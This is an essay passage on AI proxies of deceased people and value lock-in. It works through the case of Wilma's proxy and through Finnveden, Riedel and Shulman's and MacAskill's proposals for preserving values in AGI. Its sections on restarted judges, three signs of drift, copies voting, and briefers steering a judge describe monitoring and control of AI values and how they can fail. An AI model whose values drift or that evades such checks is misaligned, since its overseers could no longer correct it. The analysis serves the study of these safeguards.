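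By this standard, an extrapolated change can't be legitimate in its own right, because Wilma did nothing to bring it about and had no chance to resist it. It isn't ordinary manipulation either, since nobody altered Wilma. The AI's developers could make the weaker claim that the simulation follows a path that would have been legitimate if she had taken it. A good simulation might well support that claim, but it would still be evidence about a choice she never made, much as a prediction that a patient would have signed a directive is not a signature. The extrapolated value may deserve consideration without having the authority that her own change of mind would have had.

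Ammann also argues that blocking legitimate change can be a serious wrong, because it takes away people's freedom to shape themselves. This is a good argument against an assistant that holds a living user to her old tastes. It doesn't apply to Wilma, because freezing her proxy takes no freedom from her, but it might apply to a granddaughter if the fund paid only for the kinds of life that Wilma approved of in 2026.

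One of Ammann's worries, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, is that a value can collapse once people turn it into a number. This worry applies to both policies. When schools adopt grade averages, for example, teachers and students gradually stop noticing the curiosity that grades don't measure. A living person can sometimes catch this and correct the measure. Wilma said that a person's private memories are nobody else's business. The figure of −30 leaves out whose memories she had in mind and whether a nurse counts as an outsider. Changing it to −15 doesn't restore those details, so an extrapolating proxy could update her values and still represent them just as crudely.

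### Saying in advance how a proxy may change

The obvious compromise is to ask people, while they can still answer, how they want their values extrapolated. Yudkowsky's proposal already contains this idea, since he wants each person's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". If Fred doesn't want a certain desire to count, the process should leave it out. Wilma could likewise tell her developers which changes she would accept.

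People can bind their future selves too. Pettigrew's Fernando can irrevocably promise 10% of his pension to charity, knowing that he will prefer to give the money to his children once he retires. Parfit's young nobleman faces the same conflict over his estates. Wilma's case is different because she has no older self whose wishes could be frustrated.

A useful instruction would be fairly specific. Suppose Wilma writes that her weight on exposure may move between 20 and 40, that it may move only for reasons her oldest friend would accept, and that other people's habits are not such a reason. Her trustees can then calculate the advice at both ends of the range:

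| | Weight of 20 | Weight of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2049 implant | 0 | −10 |
| 2056 implant | +8 | +6 |

Paying for the newer implant is better than not paying at every weight in the range, and paying for the older one is better at none of them, so the trustees don't need to know where in the range she would have ended up. Limiting the weight to a range also makes drift easier to define, because a proxy that behaved as if the weight were 15 would have left its permitted range, whatever the cause.

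She could calibrate the range while she was alive. Every few years the developers could show her some extrapolated opinions, with the reasons for them, and record which ones she accepted at once, accepted after an argument, or rejected. This would let them roughly measure Yudkowsky's "distance" for her. If she rejected nearly everything, she should choose fixed values.

The instruction should state how many attempts the developers get. Suppose each run of an extrapolation has a 20% chance of producing a recommendation to pay. If the trustees order ten independent runs, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one will produce that recommendation, and they can pick that run. Yudkowsky calls this kind of selection gerrymandering and would allow his programmers about three tries. He also considers a "Last Judge", who looks at the outcome and can only approve or stop it. Wilma's friend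 could have the same limited power. If the friend rejected an update, the proxy would keep its old values, and nobody could send back a preferred alternative.

People who write advance instructions may underestimate how much they will change and set the limits on updating their values too narrowly. They also can't foresee the questions the AI system will face.

The instruction is also one of Wilma's values from 2026, and she might have changed her mind about it. A proxy that extrapolates her values could extrapolate this one too and conclude that she would now want wider limits. Allowing this would make the limits useless, so the developers have to treat something as fixed. A rule she wrote and tested herself seems a better choice for this than one a developer chose for her.

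Yudkowsky is reluctant to give people in the past this kind of veto over the future. He points out that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that many of them would have objected to some of its best features. With a veto, they might have blocked interracial marriage. Wilma could make a similar mistake, and no one could tell from her instruction. But her veto covers only one fund, and Anton can still look for the money elsewhere.

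## Locking in values for a whole civilization

If Wilma's fund refuses Anton, he can turn elsewhere. People ruled by a government that stored one group's values in much the same way would have no such choice. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make this possible on a huge scale. An institution could keep its goals in preserved minds, consult them on each new question, and pursue the same goals for millions of years.

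They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They define value lock-in as a situation in which many different values might have ended up guiding the powerful before some date, but only a few still might after it. They admit that this definition doesn't distinguish one person's rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to objections.

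### Why a mind might hold more than a text

The Bible's authors still influence people through their writing, but they didn't record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that later technology created. Finnveden and colleagues think a stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, which is a software copy of a particular person's brain, or an AI system that had talked at length with an institution's founders about how to apply their goals in difficult cases. The AI system would also keep a large amount of data about the founders to predict their views on new cases.

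The AI system is in effect a proxy for a group, and the argument is weaker for it than for the emulation. An emulation would copy whatever in the brain produces a person's judgments, including judgments she never voiced. A model built from conversations contains only what the founders said and relies on its training data for the rest. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were built from hundreds of each person's answers, but they still distinguished poorly between people on new questions. A stored mind can always give more answers than a text can, but it may not contain more information about the person.

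An institution may need a single interpretation of its founders' goals. If thousands of AI systems each interpreted those goals for themselves, they could reach slightly different conclusions and end up in conflict. A central judge could settle an unclear case, and the others could follow the ruling. Wilma's trustees have only one proxy and want to know what she valued, so in an unclear case they would be better off hearing that her record doesn't settle the question.

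The plan also assumes that developers can give an AI system the goals they intend. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarizes one reason to doubt this from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a mind's behavior in training is a poor guide to what it will want in other situations. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved this problem. They expect it to be easier for an institution with no serious rivals, because it could use human-level systems and test them for as long as it liked.

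### What error correction leaves unprotected

Preserving the data would be relatively easy. Digital data consists of discrete symbols, so a computer can compare several copies and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies about 0.001%. An earthquake can destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would also keep copies far apart.

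Error correction protects against damage but not against changes that a system makes while working correctly. An AI system has to learn about the world to act in it. If its goals were stored separately from its beliefs, like u in Jeffrey's formula, learning might not change them. But people's values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and the same could be true of AGI. New experiences might then change its values, and error correction would preserve the changed values as reliably as the original ones.

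Goals can also change because the concepts in them change. Wilma wanted outsiders kept away from a person's private memories. Suppose that by 2056 most people think of an implant's software as part of its wearer, much as they think of a pacemaker. A proxy that adopted this concept would no longer count the manufacturer's software as an outsider, so Wilma's rule would stop protecting Anton from the company even though its wording hadn't changed. Finnveden and colleagues think drift in AGI might turn out to be extremely rare, but they can't rule it out, so they describe how an institution could contain it.

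### A judge restarted for every case

The main proposed safeguard is to reserve a copy of the original mind for judging difficult cases. For each case, the institution starts this judge from its original state, gives it the relevant information and asks for a ruling. The judge's values can't have drifted over earlier cases because it hasn't handled any. More experienced systems do the everyday work. Less experienced copies supervise and test them, and the institution resets the experienced systems whenever their work allows.

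In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to being able to "conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. But anyone who did this would have to choose which founder to ask and, for Madison, at what point in his life. In 1791 James Madison argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to charter a national bank, and Alexander Hamilton argued that it did. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed the charter of a second national bank.

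Before ruling on Anton's implant, a judge restarted from 2026 would also need a briefing on how the device works, who can see the recordings and how people with dementia manage without one. Whoever writes the briefing can influence the ruling by leaving something out. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting several copies of the judge, briefing each one differently, letting some of them advise on how to brief the others, and having them all discuss the case. This makes any one briefing less important, although people or machines from the later period still write all of them.

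Restarting also has drawbacks. A judge who has heard twenty implant cases may notice a problem that nobody could see in the first, but a judge restarted before each case remembers none of the earlier ones. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that resetting human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might matter morally as well.

### Three signs of drift, tried on Wilma's proxy

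A judge that has learned new facts may rule in a way its original version wouldn't have expected, either because its values have drifted or because it is correctly applying its old values to the new facts. Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that a better-informed copy has drifted. The 2053 upgrade to Wilma's proxy is a useful test of these signs. The upgrade lowered the weight on exposure from 30 to 15, so the proxy began to recommend the 2049 implant, which it should have refused.

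One sign is that the informed copy wants something that clearly contradicts the original values, which were plain enough for any sensible listener to see the conflict. This test would catch a proxy that proposed selling Anton's recordings to pay for his care, because Wilma said that private memories are nobody else's business. It would miss the upgrade, because she never said how much privacy she would trade for how much independence, so a weight of 15 contradicts nothing she said. The test could also raise a false alarm about the 2056 implant. A one-in-ten chance of exposure seems to go against what she said, but paying is worth +7 by her original weights.

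Another sign is that a less informed copy, given an accurate summary of what the informed copy wants, would conclude that a rule it never wanted broken had been broken. The trustees could restart the proxy as it was before the upgrade and tell it that the new version would pay for a device with an even chance of exposing Anton's memories. This is worth −5 by the old weights, so the old version would object. This is probably the most useful of the three tests for a fixed-values proxy, if someone has kept the old model working.

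The old version's response depends heavily on how the trustees word the summary. "Anton will have a machine in his skull that records his life" and "Anton can stay at home, and the recordings stay in a sealed unit" both describe the 2056 implant accurately, but the old version might reject the first and welcome the second. Finnveden and colleagues note that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They suggest either defining an accurate summary strictly or setting a very high bar for the less informed copy to object.

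The old version also shares any mistake the developers made at the start, so it wouldn't object if a new version repeated it. An objection from the old version proves little about an extrapolating proxy, which is supposed to reach some conclusions that its earlier version would have disliked. The trustees could tell whether the proxy had gone too far only if Wilma had set limits in advance.

The remaining sign is that copies rule differently because they heard the arguments in a different order, or because of something else they consider irrelevant. If their errors are random, a vote removes most of them. With 11 copies, each with an independent 80% chance of judging as Wilma's values require, the majority is right about 99% of the time. But a vote can't correct an error that all the copies share, such as a misreading of her interviews.

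Copies may also disagree because they represent the person accurately. Wilma usually gave way to other people, so accurate copies of her might each side with whoever spoke to them last. An institution can treat this tendency as a fault in its judge, but a proxy's developers would first have to ask whether Wilma had it too.

If a particular argument kept causing trouble, a very cautious institution could prevent its systems from encountering it again. It could even stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden and colleagues point out that incoherent values can remain stable if nobody examines them. Wilma's developers could similarly block any discussion of whether privacy still matters as much as it did in 2026. The proxy might then pass all three tests, but it couldn't help trustees who were asking that question.

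### A ruler who goes on being consulted

MacAskill asks readers to imagine that in the 1950s Stalin could upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and without outside interference the regime could have lasted indefinitely. In the past, death limited what rulers could do. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but after he died the old practices gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments.

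Researchers disagree about how much a ruler's death matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have held power only about four years longer if he had not aged. If so, a preserved mind alone wouldn't keep a regime going for long. The danger is greater if loyal AI systems also replace the soldiers and officials who might rebel.

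A government made up entirely of emulated copies of Stalin might not be stable either. Human goals are partly about oneself, so the copies could come into conflict as each pursued its own interests. A single preserved ruler whom successors had to consult seems more plausible. For example, every new law might have to go before a copy restarted from the day the ruler died.

This ruler would be more rigid than one who lived forever. A living tyrant might tire of a policy or regret it, but nobody could change the copy's mind for longer than one hearing. The officials who briefed it would also gain a lot of power. By choosing what to tell it, they could probably get its approval for many things the ruler would have opposed, then enforce them with his authority. They would have even more influence over an imitation, because its rulings would come from the model's training wherever the ruler's record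 was thin.

### MacAskill's case against locking in early

MacAskill's best-known argument against early lock-in is that present values are probably flawed in ways people can't yet see. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he prefers open-minded, "morally exploratory" values to narrow ones if lock-in must happen, but thinks it would be better to remove the risk. If everyone knew that nobody could lock in their values, people would have less reason to race to do it first or to neglect safety in the process.

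*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never list everything they care about. A governing AI system designed in 2026 might give too little weight to digital minds that can feel. Even if most people came to see this as a serious mistake by 2050, the system might be too entrenched to correct. Wilma's interviews have a similar gap, since she may never have considered whether an AI system's own interests matter.

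Entrenchment can also begin with a temporary arrangement. MacAskill describes leaders who secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has a way to hold power permanently. Similarly, trustees who adopt a proxy for a one-year trial might depend on it too much by the end of the year to give it up.

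*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson's 2022 reply to MacAskill's book, argues that permanent lock-in would require one power with stable values to take over everything. Hanson says the only scenario MacAskill offers for this is a sudden leap in AI capability, which Hanson doubts. He thinks even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that lock-in could last forever, but people might still live under the same values for a thousand years.

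In 2025 and 2026 several researchers described ways for values to become entrenched without anyone seizing power. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn from the results, which may lead a population to settle on false beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns of lock-in when assistants don't adapt to their users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people largely because they needed people to take part, and that this reason weakens as AI replaces people. Proxies could contribute, for example by filling board seats that would otherwise go to living members.

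Öhman, in *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past*, objects to the past ruling the present through AI, even if the AI were unbiased and improved everyone's welfare. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, he says it would weaken people's capacity to begin something of their own. A proxy that extrapolates new opinions wouldn't satisfy him, because it still derives them from old records. His argument is most persuasive when living people have to obey the AI. It is less persuasive when the AI only gives opinions, since a granddaughter who hears what a proxy of her grandfather thinks can still decide to do something else.

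### Protections that might deserve to be permanent

Rejecting all lock-in has risks too, because a society that can change anything can also abolish its own freedom to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that making some basic human rights permanent might be good, and that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values. Their preferred institution would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection.

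An article in the British magazine Prospect similarly recommends protecting "meta-values", such as open debate and moral exploration, rather than any particular sexual, political or religious morality. MacAskill's later *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim* recommends aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which people could still reach a very good future even if they don't yet know what it looks like.

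The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* replies that openness and flexibility are themselves contested values, which later generations may regret. That is true, but openness is easier to defend than most values, because people who came to dislike a permanently open society could still argue against it, whereas people under a permanent religious regime might not be allowed to object.

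How a society stores a permanent right may matter as much as which right it chooses. The US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments", and American courts have often interpreted those words by the standards of their own time. A preserved drafter from 1791, when public whipping was common, would probably allow it. Finnveden and colleagues consider texts limited because they don't settle new cases, but this also lets later generations improve on the people who wrote them. So a society that wanted lasting rights might do better to preserve the words without the mind that wrote them. A quoting proxy gives Wilma's trustees similar freedom.

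MacAskill suggests setting an end date for decisions that nobody yet knows how to make. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project to build a global satellite network. It started under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project, and negotiations for permanent agreements began five years later. MacAskill adds that the period could also depend on the amount of computation done, since AI might bring a great deal of change within one calendar year.

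### What many faithful proxies would do together

Values can become entrenched without a tyrant. If much cultural change comes from one generation replacing another, as Kiley and Vaisey think, large numbers of ordinary proxies could slow a society's moral change even if each one represented its person perfectly. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that new scientific ideas gain acceptance mainly because their opponents die, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way.

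The following illustration uses invented numbers. Support for some new norm is 40% among the people who now hold influence, such as votes on the boards of foundations, and 80% among newcomers. Nobody ever changes their mind. Each year, newcomers replace 2% of the living holders. After 30 years, the original holders have 0.98³⁰, or 54.5%, of the influence, and newcomers have the other 45.5%:

Support without proxies = 0.545 × 40% + 0.455 × 80% = 58%

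Now suppose that everyone who dies leaves a proxy that keeps half of their influence and votes exactly as they did. Of the 45.5% that the original holders have given up, half stays with their proxies and half goes to newcomers:

Support with proxies = (0.545 + 0.227) × 40% + 0.227 × 80% = 49%

Supporters would gain a majority in the 15th year without proxies, but not until the 35th with them. The last column of the table shows the result if each proxy expires after 20 years and a newcomer takes over its influence.

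| Time from now | No proxies | Permanent proxies | Proxies that expire after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 58% | 49% | 53% |
| 100 years | 75% | 57% | 73% |
| Eventually | 80% | 60% | 80% |

Permanent proxies therefore delay the change and also cap support at 60%, because the original holders' proxies keep half of the original influence forever. Newcomers leave proxies too, so proxies for the dead would hold 26% of all influence after 30 years and more than half after 70. If proxies expired after 20 years, their share would level off at about 17%.

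The proxies might also influence the living. If newcomers grew up taking advice from the proxies and only 70% came to support the norm, support after 30 years would be 47%. This would be a small version of the feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

Updating the proxies' values would do little to help. In the illustration people never change their minds, so a proxy that perfectly extrapolated its person's views would vote exactly like a frozen one. Real adults sometimes change their minds, as many did on gay rights, and accurate extrapolation would reflect that. But if most change in a society's values comes from new people, an accurate forecast of what the dead would now think still leaves out most of it. Developers could make the proxies follow public opinion instead, but then they would no longer represent individual people.

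Longer human lives would have a similar effect. The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* argues that if people routinely lived very long lives, fewer births would slow the turnover of generations, which could impede moral progress. In a discussion of *Against immortality*, one participant gives a strong defense of life extension, saying that waiting 200 years to reduce the risk of permanent totalitarian rule would mean letting billions of people die early. This defense doesn't apply to proxies, because switching one off doesn't shorten anyone's life, so it is much harder to justify giving them lasting influence.

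In the illustration, the proxies' resistance would protect people from a cruel new norm, but they would resist a good one just as much. As the dead gained influence, the living would be less able to correct mistakes about which norms to adopt. The assumption that proxies keep half of each person's influence is extreme. Most people's influence disappears when they die, and a proxy would keep some only if the law or other people let it.

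### Where the comparison with one person fails

A private memorial has no power over people who don't use it. If a man talks to a griefbot of his grandfather, the griefbot has zero influence in the illustration, however old-fashioned its opinions are, unless it changes how he votes or treats others. Freezing its values may be unwise for him, but it doesn't lock in values for a civilization, even on a small scale. The comparison with civilization-wide lock-in becomes more relevant as proxies gain money, votes or offices that other people can't avoid. Wilma's proxy falls in between because it advises on money that Anton needs but doesn't own.

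Wilma can consent to having her own values frozen, but a civilization that locks in its values also binds future people, who will have their own opinions and were never asked. Even with a single proxy, Wilma's consent covers only what the proxy says in her name. It doesn't cover Anton, or great-grandchildren born after her death who might still depend on the fund in 2100.

Trust law often limits how long the dead can control private property, and proxies with power over other people could have a similar limit. MacAskill's renewal rule would suit these proxies. Each would lose its influence after 20 years unless the people it affected chose to keep it. Only living people should vote on the renewal. In the illustration, permanent proxies would have 26% of the votes after 30 years, which could easily be enough for them to keep themselves in place.
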